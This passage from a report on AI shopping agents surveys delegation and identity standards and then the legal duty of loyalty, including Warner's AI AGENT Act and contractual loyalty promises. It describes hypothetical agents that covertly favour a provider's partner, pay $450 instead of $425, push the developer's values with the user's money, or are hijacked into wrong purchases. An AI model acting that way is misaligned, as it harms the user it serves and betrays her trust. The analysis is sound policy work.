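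As a compromise, the shop can receive proof of authority along with Alice's name, encrypted so that only an agreed auditor can read it. The auditor decrypts the name only in a dispute, so the shop can pursue Alice if there is one but otherwise never learns who she is. Alice has to trust the auditor, whose key would be an obvious target for thieves. The shop may not need even an encrypted name for a prepaid order, while a lender would probably insist on knowing her name from the start.

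Shops may ask for more than this for commercial reasons. Flanagan notes that an agent which compares prices and buys exactly what its user needs, without showing her any advertisements, threatens some business models. A shop that can no longer advertise to Alice during the purchase has a motive to find out who she is. A rule that every agent must identify its user would give the shop that information even when the order carries no risk.

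## How the proposals compare with existing federation and authorisation standards

Before a shop can rely on a token that names Alice and her agent to accept an order, somebody must issue such tokens, the shop must have a reason to trust the issuer, and Alice must be able to give and withdraw her consent. Established login and permission standards already provide much of this. Some proposals for agents combine those standards, some add to them, and some replace parts of them.

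### Where the established standards stop

OAuth assumes that the shop's authorisation server can recognise the agent and that Alice is there to approve the request. OpenID Connect assumes that whoever acts after the login is Alice.

Many employers and universities use an older standard for logins, the Security Assertion Markup Language (SAML). When an employee opens an outside application, the application sends her browser to her employer's identity provider. The identity provider authenticates her and returns a signed document, called an assertion, through the browser. The application can check the signature because its operator and the employer exchanged keys beforehand or belong to a federation that publishes its members' keys.

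SAML is designed for a person who starts a session in a browser. Otsuka and colleagues graded ten standards and guidelines for use with agents, and SAML was the only one they failed outright. The failing grade is fair for an agent that tries to log in by itself. But OAuth's token exchange also accepts SAML assertions, so a company could use SAML for login and OAuth for delegation, letting an agent exchange an employee's assertion for a token that names both the employee and the agent.

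SAML and OpenID Connect usually require an arrangement between the organisations involved. OpenID Federation reduces the number of arrangements by letting organisations vouch for one another:

1. Alice's provider publishes a signed statement on its own domain, with its keys and the names of the organisations that vouch for it.
2. One of those organisations, perhaps an industry body, signs a statement about the provider's keys. It can also restrict what the provider may claim about itself.
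3. The shop follows the statements upwards until it reaches a trust anchor, an organisation that it has already decided to trust.

An accredited body can also sign a trust mark certifying that a member has met some requirement, such as passing an audit. All this works only if the shop and the provider share a trust anchor, and on the open web they may not. The chain also covers only organisations, so it could show that provider.example belongs to a recognised industry body, but not that Alice asked for anything.

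### Combining what exists

AIMS, the stack that Kasselman and colleagues assembled from workload identity and OAuth, is the most developed attempt to combine existing standards. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) focuses on agents that act for users. It combines OAuth extensions for identity across organisations, policy rules, evidence of the user's consent and delegation over several steps. The user still consents through an authorisation server, and the shop has to trust the servers that issue the tokens.

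The OpenID Foundation's AuthZEN group works on a narrower problem, standardising how a service queries a separate policy engine about whether to allow an action. In June 2026 the group approved two working-group drafts with agents in mind (OpenID Foundation, 2026). One covers tools that agents reach through MCP, and the other covers requests that a policy engine cannot authorise until something else happens, such as an approval. Under the second draft, if Alice's agent asked to spend more than usual, the shop could find out that the purchase needs her approval instead of simply refusing it.

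Tested software already exists for most of the parts in such combinations, but the weak points are where the parts connect. For example, a server can exchange a token that is bound to the agent's private key for one that isn't.

### Adding agents to OpenID Connect

OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A), a proposal by a single engineer, Nagabhushanaradhya, adds fields about the agent to the ID token. The token must identify the agent's type, model, provider and running instance, and whoever most recently delegated authority to it. The authorisation server issues the token after the user has logged in and explicitly approved the delegation.

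An optional field records the whole delegation chain. If Alice's agent passed her order to the price-comparison agent, it might contain:

```json
"delegation_chain": [
  {
    "iss": "https://login.shop.example",
    "sub": "customer-48213",
    "aud": "shopping-agent",
    "delegated_at": 1796436000,
    "scope": "orders:read orders:create"
  },
  {
    "iss": "https://login.shop.example",
    "sub": "shopping-agent",
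    "aud": "price-agent",
    "delegated_at": 1796436120,
    "scope": "orders:create"
  }
]
```

In each step, `sub` names the party giving authority and `aud` names the party receiving it. The shop checks that the steps are in order, that the receiver in one step is the giver in the next, and that the scope never grows. It must also trust every issuer in the chain and enforce any constraints, such as a time limit.

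This is much more useful than OAuth's nested list of actors, because the shop can see what each agent was allowed to do. But signatures on the individual steps are optional, and without them the shop has to trust that the server that issued the token recorded the earlier steps correctly. Scopes are also easy to compare only if everyone uses the same names for them.

OIDC-A keeps OpenID Connect's registration step and adds details to it, such as the models that an agent supports. Because it still requires registration, it does little for a shop that has never dealt with Alice's provider. An optional field gives the agent's "trust level", but the shop can rely on it only as far as it trusts whoever assigned it.

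### Reaching a user who is not at a browser

Two unrelated proposals are called AAuth. The earlier one, by Jonathan Rosenberg and Patrick White, extends OAuth for users who cannot follow a link to a login page. Their slides for the IETF's OAuth working group, *AI Authorization (AAuth)*, call this the "truck driver problem". Someone telephones an AI agent, which then needs access to her account. Companies may solve this by giving the agent its own account that can reach every customer's data. Rosenberg and White want the agent to get a token for the caller instead.

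They also address an agent that discovers, hours into a task, that it needs another permission:

1. The authorisation server describes its scopes in plain language, so that the model can choose one.
2. The agent requests that scope.
3. The server contacts the user by some other route and asks her to approve.
4. The agent collects the token later, once she has answered.

The shop has to trust its own authorisation server, as in ordinary OAuth, and the server needs a reliable way to reach Alice. Her approval matters more than usual because a model that misreads a description might request more access than it needs.

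OpenID already has a standard for contacting a user on another device, Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA). In *Review of draft-rosenberg-oauth-aauth-00*, Hardt (2025) objected that CIBA is for authentication rather than authorisation, and another participant replied that the standard has a section on obtaining the user's consent or authorisation. Otsuka and colleagues object on practical grounds that people cannot answer such requests as fast as agents can make them. That objection would also apply to Rosenberg and White's approach.

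### Dick Hardt's replacement

The other AAuth comes from Dick Hardt, who edited OAuth 2.0 and co-edits OAuth 2.1. *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) gives every running agent its own identifier and key, which any service can check without prior registration. The agent signs every request, and the protocol has no bearer tokens. A new party, the person server, keeps track of what the user has approved and answers services on her behalf.

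Alice's purchase could work like this:

1. Her provider issues the agent a token that ties an identifier, such as `aauth:shopping.7f3c@provider.example`, to the agent's public key. The token also names Alice's person server and should last no more than 24 hours.
2. The agent sends the person server a "mission", a plain-language description of the job. Alice can ask questions or request changes before she approves it. A hash then fixes the approved text.
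3. The agent sends a signed request to the shop. The shop fetches the provider's public key and checks the signatures. It returns a resource token, which names the shop, the agent and the scope it asked for, and is addressed to Alice's person server.
4. The person server compares the request with the mission and with Alice's earlier decisions. If it agrees, it issues an authorisation token tied to the agent's key.
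5. The agent signs its next request and attaches this token. The shop applies its own rules and accepts or refuses.

Hardt also describes simpler and more elaborate arrangements. A shop can decide from the agent's identity alone, or run its own consent page. A large shop can have an access server that deals with person servers on its behalf. The August version had four such modes, and by late September Hardt described five.

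The shop has to trust the person server's confirmation that Alice consented. Anyone can run such a server, so a fraudster could set one up and confirm the consent of people who do not exist. The shop treats a customer as a different person if a different server confirms her consent. This stops a fake server from taking over an existing account, but it does not establish that a new customer is trustworthy.

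Alice's protection depends on who runs the person server. Hardt allows either the agent's provider or the person who sets up the agent to choose it, and one company may fill several roles. If her provider runs both the agent and the person server, the company that might gain from a bad purchase also decides whether the purchase fits her mission. An independent person server would be a better check on the provider, but it would see every service her agent requests access to through it. The agent also sends a hash of the mission to each shop it visits under that mission. Two shops could link her visits by comparing hashes, even if neither could read the mission's text.

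### Identifiers without a central issuer

A decentralised identifier (DID) is an address that its owner creates from a public key, so nobody else has to issue it. Anyone can look up the keys that belong to it, often in a blockchain. Other parties can then attach verifiable credentials, such as an auditor's statement about an agent's model.

Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, argue that central registration does not suit agents that people can copy, alter and retire within seconds. Their ABCD framework combines four kinds of evidence:

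- a hash of the model and a record of its origin (algorithmic);
- measurements of how the agent performs over time (behavioural);
- a DID and its keys (cryptographic);
- a time-limited grant from a human who is responsible for the agent (delegation).

The framework links the user's existing login, which she keeps, to the agent's identity. It can also tie collateral to the agent's actions. This could help a shop that knows nothing about the agent's owner, because the shop would have a claim on the money if something went wrong.

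The evidence about the model is less convincing. Ramil and colleagues leave trusted hardware out of their design so that it works on any machine. A shop therefore has no hardware evidence that the model answering is the one with the published hash. They rely on behaviour to reveal a swap, and prove under stated assumptions that it does. But software tests of model identity have had serious trouble with compressed copies. The DID doesn't help either, since they assume in their threat model that an attacker can register new DIDs at almost no cost.

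Saavedra Martinez (2026), in *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration*, tries to connect older login systems with decentralised ones. The user signs a Delegation Grant, which names the agent and limits what it may do. The agent can pass on a narrower grant. A verifier evaluates a single function:

Verify(C, π, Δ, P, S) → true or false

For Alice's order, C would be the credentials, π the proof that the agent has the right keys, and Δ the chain of grants from Alice to the agent that places the order. P is the shop's policy, including whom it trusts, and S is current information about cancellations. The function returns true only if every part passes.

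A "trust gateway" first converts credentials from different systems into one common format, so the shop doesn't have to support each system. However, a mistake in the conversion could let a bad grant through. Blockchain storage is optional. The design is still conceptual. The hardest input to supply is P, because somebody still has to tell the shop which issuers deserve trust.

People who work on decentralised identity have not settled on an alternative to OAuth. Kesselman (2025) announced a group at the Decentralized Identity Foundation that planned to examine how well OAuth suits agents and to look at object capabilities, which are permissions that travel with a request much as macaroons do.

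### The schemes side by side

Both AAuth proposals and the framework by Liu and colleagues are individual Internet-Drafts, while AIMS and the two AuthZEN documents have the backing of a working group. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF, and it lapses after six months unless someone updates or replaces it. Flanagan (2026) points out in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that a working group may discuss a proposal without having accepted it. If a working group adopts a draft, the group decides what goes into the text, but the draft is still not a standard.

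In the table, "yes" means the scheme itself provides the feature. "Partly" means the feature is optional, relies on another standard or covers only some cases.

| Scheme | Names the agent | Names the user | Limits the task | Survives several hops | Works between strangers | Carries attestation | Can be revoked | Says anything about loyalty | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth with its extensions | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | No | Standards in wide use |
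| OpenID Connect | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | No | Partly | No | Standard in wide use |
| SAML | No | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | No | Standard in wide use |
| OpenID Federation | Partly | No | No | No | Yes, with a shared trust anchor | No | Yes | No | OpenID specification |
| AIMS | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No | IETF working-group draft |
| Three-token design by South and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Partly | No | Yes | No | Research proposal |
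| AIP (Prakash) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Expiry only | No | Individual draft with working code |
| AP2 mandates | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No | Mostly expiry | No | Version 0.2, moving to the FIDO Alliance |
| OIDC-A | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No | One author's proposal |
| AAuth (Rosenberg and White) | As OAuth | Yes | As OAuth | As OAuth | No | No | As OAuth | No | Individual draft |
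| AAuth (Hardt) | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Individual draft, a few deployments |
| ABCD | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Partly | No | Partly | No | Research proposal |
| Delegation Grants | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No | Conceptual design |

The loyalty column is the same in every row. Hardt's person server comes closest to an exception because it is meant to represent the user, but it checks whether a purchase fits the mission, not whether it was the best one for her.

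Only one entry in the column on strangers is "yes", and it depends on a shared trust anchor. Several schemes let a shop automatically verify an unfamiliar agent's name, but none gives the shop a reason to trust a company it has never heard of.

### Whether to patch OAuth or replace it

Hardt first objects to how OAuth handles registration. Each server issues its own client identifiers, so "a client_id at Google is meaningless at GitHub". That was tolerable when developers knew in advance which services their software would call, but agents find services as they work. Otsuka and colleagues add that OAuth has no way to chain several delegations.

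Defenders of the existing standards reply that most of the missing features already exist as extensions, and that a new protocol would divide a field that already has too many protocols. Alice's purchase partly supports both sides.

Suppose Alice's agent finds the $425 offer at 2 a.m., at a shop where she has no account. Registration is no longer much of an obstacle in OAuth, because the agent can identify itself with a web address where its details are published. Consent is harder, because the shop's authorisation server requires Alice to log in and she is asleep. Under Hardt's AAuth, her person server could give consent based on the mission she approved earlier, and the shop could immediately open an account for her. This is an advantage if the shop accepts a person server it does not know. An AP2 mandate could also authorise the purchase if Alice had included the shop in advance.

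The complaint about fixed scopes is weaker, because OAuth's detailed authorisation requests can already express a limit of $499.99 and ordinary software at the shop can enforce it. Hardt's basic request still uses scopes such as `orders:create`, with the price limit in the text of the mission. A mission is better for conditions that have no standard field, such as "only from a seller who will take it back if it doesn't fit". But that text has to be interpreted for each request, and Hardt allows an AI to do this. A hijacked agent could then write a persuasive justification for the wrong purchase.

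Neither the proposals nor the existing standards fully handle the payment agent at the end of Alice's delegation chain. OAuth's token exchange extension can list the earlier agents but not what each was allowed to do. OAuth itself doesn't impose this limit, because it lets whoever issues an access token choose the format. A shop could therefore issue a Biscuit and let agents narrow its permissions. In Hardt's AAuth, an agent can have helpers one level down and obtains their authorisation tokens for them. A separate company such as compare.example can act as an agent with its own identity.

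Good evidence supports the worry about fragmentation. The IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026) record a meeting of the OAuth working group on 1 June. George Fletcher, who had used Claude to help sort the proposals, counted 32 drafts on agents and delegation in six months. Seven dealt with delegation alone, and several authors were competing for the name AIP. Fletcher said there was too much for one person to read. Bjorn Hjelm complained that people were proposing solutions before they had agreed on the problem.

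Hardt told the same meeting that OAuth lacks the right foundation, but that people whose deployments need only a little more should keep extending it. He reported three deployments of AAuth, with four on the way. Pieter Kasselman, the lead author of AIMS, thought that companies need extensions within months, while replacing infrastructure could take nearly a decade. But Fletcher, who has worked on delegation, thought that OAuth's two fields for the user and the actor were not enough.

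The two approaches may also converge. The working group's charter text, published by the IETF, includes new mechanisms for agents that work across organisations. In September the group discussed using HTTP Message Signatures, which AAuth uses for every request, to tie OAuth tokens to keys. At a joint meeting in November, the OAuth and WIMSE groups discussed, as Flanagan reports, whether a client identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. Hardt's design already gives each running copy its own identifier.

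The case for extending OAuth is stronger where Alice already has an account at the shop and uses one agent. Developers can build that today with published standards. Replacing OAuth has more to offer when the shop is new to Alice and she is away, though supporters of replacement have not yet shown that it works at scale. Neither approach helps much if services do not adopt it. A community group of the OpenID Foundation (2026), answering a NIST request for information, described a gap between the fine-grained control people expect and what organisations have implemented. That gap would initially be wider for a new protocol than it is for OAuth now.

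### NIST's choice

NIST has chosen to build on existing standards. In a February 2026 concept paper, it proposed a demonstration project and asked for comments until 2 April. It was considering MCP, OAuth and its extensions, OpenID Connect and SPIFFE. It also listed SCIM, which is used to create, update and delete accounts across many systems, and Next Generation Access Control, which supports detailed rules that can change after certain events.

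NIST's list does not include either version of AAuth or any scheme based on decentralised identifiers, though NIST invited other suggestions. A company that retires an agent could use SCIM to remove the agent's accounts from every connected service, a task that most of the agent proposals do not cover.

NIST also asked questions that the listed standards do not answer: how an agent might convey the intent behind an action, how to give an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do, how to tie a person's approval to the agent's identity, and how to limit the damage after a successful prompt injection. The eventual product would be a practice guide with a working example built from commercially available technology.

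According to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. That shows wide interest but not agreement. In November the project was still at the planning stage.

In August, NIST used the comments in a first post on agent identity. It kept to its choice of existing standards but conceded that consumers are a harder case than companies, because a shop has little or no control over the identity of a customer's agent. The FIDO Alliance is looking at ways to issue agents with credentials tied to their users, though NIST described this work as early-stage. NIST also expects people to keep sharing passwords with agents until the secure method is just as easy.

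In the comments on the post, one reader objected that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does with that access. Another, from a company that sells an alternative, wanted a new architecture because every organisation in a chain adds administrators and systems that a shop must trust. Both points are sound, but the first applies equally to a new authorisation protocol.

In August, NIST announced that its next post would highlight principles for durable agent design. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), the second post, followed on 27 October. Its tenets are guidance for designers, not a new protocol.

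The planned project would not cover Alice's purchase at first. Its suggested uses are office work, security and software development, all inside organisations that can control their agents. NIST set aside the problem of external agents from untrusted sources and said later stages could address agents that individuals use.

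## The duty of loyalty in law and contract

When Alice's agent buys the item at $450 instead of $425 because its provider has a deal with the seller, every credential the shop checks is valid. Riedl and Desai use agency law to explain what is wrong with the purchase.

An agency relationship starts when two people agree that one will act for the other, under the other's control. American courts often consult the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's summary of agency rules. Some of these rules concern the agent's authority. If Alice gave a human shopper a $500 limit and he spent $550, he would have to cover the extra $50. If he spent $450, he would be within the limit, so the rules on authority would not help her.

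The duty of loyalty requires the shopper to act for Alice's benefit throughout the job and forbids him to use his position to gain something for himself. Riedl and Desai give the example of an agent whose principal sends him to buy 100 widgets for $10,000. He finds them for $9,000, bills her for $10,000 and keeps the difference. He has broken the duty even though he delivered the widgets within the budget. A human shopper who took a commission on Alice's order without telling her would also break it, even if both sellers charged $425, because he would have profited from his position.

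The duty is deliberately general because Alice cannot foresee every choice her shopper will face and write a rule for each one.

An agent can also be disloyal when nobody pays a commission. Riedl and Desai imagine an agent that is asked to buy a phonograph and chooses the more expensive of two identical models because its seller has promised to help end animal cruelty, a cause that fits the values the developer trained into the agent. The agent has then spent the user's money to promote the developer's values. If the user had asked for an ethical seller, the same purchase would have been loyal.

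### Why the duty does not pass to software or its provider

Genasci Smith and colleagues explain that the law treats a program as an instrument of the person who uses it. The provider, unlike the program, can make agreements and pay damages, but they doubt that courts would impose a duty of loyalty on it. An agency relationship, they argue, requires the principal to control the agent's actions directly, and Alice has no such control over the provider. They concede that a company that offers to transact for her comes close to the traditional role of an agent, but they still expect that creating the duty would require a statute or regulation.

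A fiduciary is someone who must by law put another person's interests first. According to *The Fiduciary in the Machine* (2026), an essay from the US law firm ZwillGen, a model developer owes duties to its shareholders and perhaps to the companies that buy its product, but has no inherent fiduciary duty to the people who end up using it. A wealth manager or hospital that deploys an agent is already a fiduciary for its clients or patients, while the company behind a shopping app usually isn't one for its users.

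Some providers would say they only supply technology. Consumer Reports' *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents* describes three possible relationships between providers and users, which the lawyer Diana Stern set out. The provider can be a fiduciary, a contractor whose duties depend on the agreement, or a technology provider that supplies a tool and leaves the user with the risk. The technology-provider view is reasonable if Alice chooses the model, writes the instructions and runs the program herself. The Ninth Circuit took a similar view of Perplexity's Comet agent when it held that the user was the one accessing Amazon, although that case was not about loyalty.

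The view is much less convincing when the provider writes instructions that Alice cannot see and earns money from what she buys. Toolmakers don't normally profit from each use of the tool. Riedl and Desai also point to OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave. In the February 2025 version, a model should follow the platform's instructions first, then the developer's and then the user's. A provider could use such an order to put a preferred seller ahead of Alice's wish for a low price.

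Providers already have financial reasons to influence what users buy. IAPP's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI and proposes a fix* reports that OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026 for American adults on its Free and Go plans, with personalised advertising on by default. Amazon's Alexa for Shopping recommends products partly from a customer's shopping history. Genasci Smith and colleagues object that Amazon does not tell customers how the agent weighs Amazon's own products and advertisers against the alternatives. Alice would have trouble finding out whether an agent had bought her a worse product, though neither example shows that this has happened to anyone.

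Other areas of law leave much of this uncovered. Product liability covers defective and dangerous products, but ZwillGen points out that a product can be safe, work as its maker intended and still serve the maker at the user's expense. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive practices. Its 2024 AI cases concerned companies that exaggerated what their products could do, such as DoNotPay, which advertised an AI lawyer. Genasci Smith and colleagues think the FTC's power over unfair practices could extend to an agent that favours its provider's partners, but the FTC has not yet shown whether it agrees.

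### A duty on developers and deployers

Genasci Smith and colleagues want Congress to create the duty. It would apply both to the developer that trained the model and to the deployer that offers the agent to users. They propose at least four obligations:

1. Disclose any commercial relationship that could influence the agent, such as a referral fee or a share of revenue.
2. Do not steer users towards the company's own products or its partners in ways that materially undermine their interests.
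3. Use the data that an agent collects only to carry out the user's instructions, unless she gives informed consent to something else.
4. Get the user's explicit consent before certain high-stakes actions, for example in financial services.

The provider in the $450 case has broken the first obligation if it kept the deal secret. Whether it has broken the second depends on what counts as "materially". Alice lost $25, about 6% of the price, and the provider could argue that this is too little. The third obligation would apply even if she lost nothing. Genasci Smith and colleagues compare it to the rule that lawyers breach their duty if they trade shares on a client's confidential information, even if the client isn't harmed.

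A rule that only required disclosure would be cheaper, but they argue that it would fail. A user needs time, attention and some skill to use a disclosure, and another provider to switch to if she dislikes what she reads. She may also never see the options her agent rejected. Alice might read that her provider "may receive commissions from some sellers" and still not know that the item was available for $425. The agent may even accept a website's terms on her behalf, so that nobody reads them.

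The proposal would make a company a fiduciary only when an agent under its control uses authority that a user has delegated, and only for that task. The model is the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), which makes a company that serves a pension plan a fiduciary to the extent that it performs certain functions, such as exercising discretion over the plan's assets. ZwillGen uses the same law to show that a company can owe this duty to people it has no direct relationship with. Genasci Smith and colleagues would start with healthcare and finance, where professionals already owe such duties. The duty might therefore not cover Alice's shopping agent until a later stage.

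### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia has proposed a federal law that would cover shopping. His office published a discussion draft on 29 June 2026. In Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), as the draft is titled, users would gain the right to send an agent of their choice to any online platform with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers. The platform would have to give the agent access on the same terms as the user. In return, the agent would have duties to her:

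| Duty in the June draft | What it would mean for Alice's order |
|---|---|
| Do not benefit the agent to the user's detriment | The agent could not gain from a purchase that leaves her worse off |
| Avoid foreseeable harm and meet her reasonable expectations | The agent would normally have to choose the $425 offer if the items and terms were the same |
| Protect her data and use it only for the task | The provider could not sell the data or use it for advertising |
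| Act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person | A careless search that missed the $425 offer could be a breach |
| Keep real-time records and show them to her | She could check what the agent did |
| Pass authority to another company's agent only with her specific permission | She would have to approve the comparison agent, which would then owe her the same duties |

Read literally, the first duty's ban on benefiting the agent does not cover a benefit to its provider, because the draft defines the agent as software. The second duty probably prohibits the $450 purchase anyway, since few people expect their agent to pay more for an identical item. But Congress could remove the doubt by adding "or its provider".

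Providers would have to take reasonable measures to make their agents comply, and would be responsible for a pattern of violations. Users could not waive the duties through the terms of service or any other form of consent. This is stricter than ordinary agency law, which generally lets a principal accept a conflict of interest after a full explanation. The draft may be more lenient on a secret commission that does not harm Alice, because its rule against self-dealing requires some detriment to her.

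Providers would also have to register with the FTC before their agents used the platforms' interfaces. The FTC could let them register by declaring that they comply, and it or an approved certifier would then have 180 days to evaluate them. Certification would create a presumption that the provider meets its duties, which the FTC could rebut with evidence. A certifier could not get most of its revenue from a single provider or platform, but it could get all of it from the industry as a whole. The FTC could remove a provider that broke the rules, and would have to count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine. Alice would have to register too if she wrote an agent for her own use, because the draft counts such a user as a provider.

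The bill's definition covers only agents that deal with large platforms, so an agent that bought only from small shops would have no duties under it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the bill also does not address agents that control the user's browser and act as if they were the user, as Comet does. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that the bill would have NIST find or write standards for verifying agents and their permissions, but would not require providers to adopt them. They suggest making adoption a condition of registration.

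Warner introduced the bill on 21 July as S. 5051. The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), the official record, lists no other sponsor and shows that the bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. It was already a formal bill in August, when Genasci Smith and colleagues still called it a discussion draft. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the committee to change it. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and Warner would have to introduce the bill again if it had not passed by then.

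### Promising loyalty in a contract

A provider does not have to wait for Congress, because it can promise loyalty in its own terms. Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, a report for the Stanford Loyal Agents Initiative, examined whether the leading model makers do this. On 19 April 2026 he reviewed the consumer terms for Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, along with some business terms. He distinguishes four postures:

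| Posture | What the terms do | Where Greenwood found it |
|---|---|---|
| Express disclaimer | Deny that the company is the customer's agent or fiduciary | OpenAI's and xAI's business terms |
| Implicit risk allocation | Do not deny agency, but leave most of the risk with the user | All four consumer products |
| Silence | Neither deny agency nor clearly shift the risk | No strong example |
| Express acceptance | Promise defined duties, such as loyalty or confidentiality | None of the four |

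Paying for a better plan did not change the result. Under Anthropic's terms, for example, the user is responsible for the actions Claude takes and should confirm its output independently. The terms limit Anthropic's liability to $100 or what the user paid over the previous six months, whichever is greater. Google's limit is $200 or a year's fees. Alice's main obstacle is that nobody promised to find her the best price. The liability limits matter less, because her $25 loss is well below both.

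These are model makers' terms, but an agent provider that builds on one of their models can promise its users more than the model maker promises the provider. Greenwood recommends that agent providers promise specific duties whose performance an outsider can check, an approach he calls Observable Contractual Loyalty. His sample contract requires the provider to carry out authorised tasks, stay within the user's limits, act loyally and with care, and disclose conflicts. A separate file records the limits, such as a maximum price, approved sellers and excluded products. Because the duties come from the contract, a user would not have to persuade a court that she and the provider had an agency relationship.

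Greenwood turns the duty of loyalty into the rule "no recommendation influenced by vendor compensation without disclosure". A provider could read this as permission to favour a partner as long as it discloses the deal, and Alice could still pay $450. A promise that payments from sellers will never affect the agent's choice would protect her better.

Greenwood also incorporates section 10(b) of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that most US states have adopted. In his reading, it may let a user cancel a mistaken electronic transaction if the system gave her no chance to confirm or correct it, depending on the state and the facts. An agent that asks "Shall I buy this for $450?" gives Alice that chance. But if it does not mention the $425 offer, her confirmation does not make the purchase loyal.

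Companies that sell software to law firms show that providers can accept such duties and stay in business. Communications between lawyers and clients are privileged, so the other side in a lawsuit generally cannot demand to see them. In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), a federal appeals court extended the privilege to an accountant who worked as the lawyer's agent and whose help the lawyer needed to give legal advice. Software companies that want law firms as customers therefore often agree to act as the firms' confidential agents within set limits. Greenwood contrasts these companies with consumer AI services. In February 2026 a federal court refused to protect material that a criminal defendant had produced with the public version of Claude on his own initiative.

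The comparison proves less about consumers than Greenwood hopes, because law firms have a professional reason to insist on these terms and enough money to make a supplier negotiate. Alice has to accept standard terms or go without. Greenwood thinks some providers will offer loyalty as a premium feature, but then the users with the least money would be the most likely to have a disloyal agent.

A published promise also has to be part of the agreement with the user. Greenwood warns that a provider that posts a loyalty document on its website but leaves it out of its terms is "performing, not contracting". The provider's software has to match the promise too. If the contract requires Alice's approval for purchases above $200, the software should be unable to complete such a purchase without her approval.

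### Cost, vagueness and small losses

Greenwood considers providers' fear of full liability under agency law legitimate, because an open-ended duty across millions of users and every kind of task would be hard to price or insure. He proposes limiting the duty to listed tasks and amounts. A provider that accepted even this limited duty might be unable to recover its losses from the model maker if the model caused a breach, so it would need to charge for the risk.

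A duty of loyalty would also threaten some ways of making money. Davis Wright Tremaine predicts that the AI AGENT Act would push providers away from behavioural advertising and towards subscriptions or flat fees. Some free agents might disappear, which would be a loss to people who rarely use one. But users still pay for an agent that is free to install if it adds $25 to an order, and a visible fee would at least let Alice compare providers. Genasci Smith and colleagues add that companies in healthcare and finance already manage to combine duties to patients and clients with duties to shareholders.

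Another objection is that nobody can define a user's "best interests". Alice may care about price, delivery time, quality and returns without knowing how she would rank them, so even a loyal agent can make a choice she dislikes. ZwillGen warns that loyalty is harder to audit from outcomes than accuracy is. But the core of the duty is narrower than serving "best interests". An investigator can establish that a seller's payment changed the agent's choice without knowing the best possible purchase, but she needs access to the provider's instructions and commercial deals.

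Specific promises like Greenwood's make a breach easier to prove, but they cover only the conflicts that the drafters thought of. For example, a provider that promises to ignore commissions may keep that promise and still be disloyal by favouring sellers that give it free advertising. A general duty of loyalty would cover that arrangement, but there would be more argument about what the duty requires. It is therefore better to combine a general duty in law with specific promises in the contract.

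Enforcement may be the hardest problem. A provider that steers a million orders, at an extra $25 each, costs its users $25 million. But no individual will sue over $25, and most will never learn of it. Genasci Smith and colleagues conclude that private lawsuits would not be enough, even if a statute allowed them. They want companies to report serious incidents to the FTC, including unauthorised actions and financial damage. Reporting would help with an agent that empties a bank account, but a provider that profits from small overcharges is unlikely to report itself.

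The AI AGENT Act deals with scale better, because the FTC could bring a single case covering all million orders. The agency would still need evidence. The June draft requires records of actions the agent took for the user, but a provider could argue that ignoring an offer the agent saw was not an action. Requiring records of the main alternatives and their prices would make this kind of disloyalty much easier to detect.

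### Duties to other people

Riedl and Desai describe bots that book restaurant tables and then resell the reservations. Such a bot can be perfectly loyal to its owner, but the restaurant's regular customers have to pay extra, and the table stays empty if nobody buys the reservation. Riedl and Desai want agents to disclose whom they represent, so that a restaurant can accept a customer's assistant and turn away a reseller. Alice's agent could properly keep her maximum price secret from a seller, but her interest in a low price would not excuse fraud.

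Agency law also protects the shop when an agent goes beyond its instructions. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, if Alice has given the shop good reason to believe that a human shopper may buy for her, she can be bound by his purchase even if she had privately told him not to make it. If he had no authority at all, the shop can generally recover its loss from him. With a software agent, nobody has the shopper's liability for that loss unless the provider accepts it or a court assigns it.

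Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the AI AGENT Act does not settle when an agent can bind its user, or who bears the loss when a genuine agent acts without authority. If Alice asks for "a good hotel in New York" and the agent books a room that costs far more than she expected, she, the hotel and the provider could each argue that another should pay. The June draft would set up a working group of federal agencies to propose ways to protect businesses from agents' fraud, misuse and honest mistakes. Riedl and Desai note that a card company can often reverse a disputed payment. That may satisfy Alice but leave an honest hotel with an empty room and no income from it.

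## Testing whether an agent is loyal

A duty of loyalty, in a statute or a contract, helps Alice only if someone can tell when an agent has broken it. She can't easily tell, because she doesn't see the offers the agent passed over. Even if she later finds the $425 offer, she can't tell whether the agent ignored it to benefit her provider or missed it.

Agents sometimes miss cheaper offers. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had models choose between products that were identical except that one cost less. When the discount was 1%, GPT-4o failed to pick the cheapest product more than 25% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet more than 63%. Errors were much rarer with a 10% discount. Nobody had paid to cause these mistakes, so a single poor purchase is weak evidence of disloyalty.

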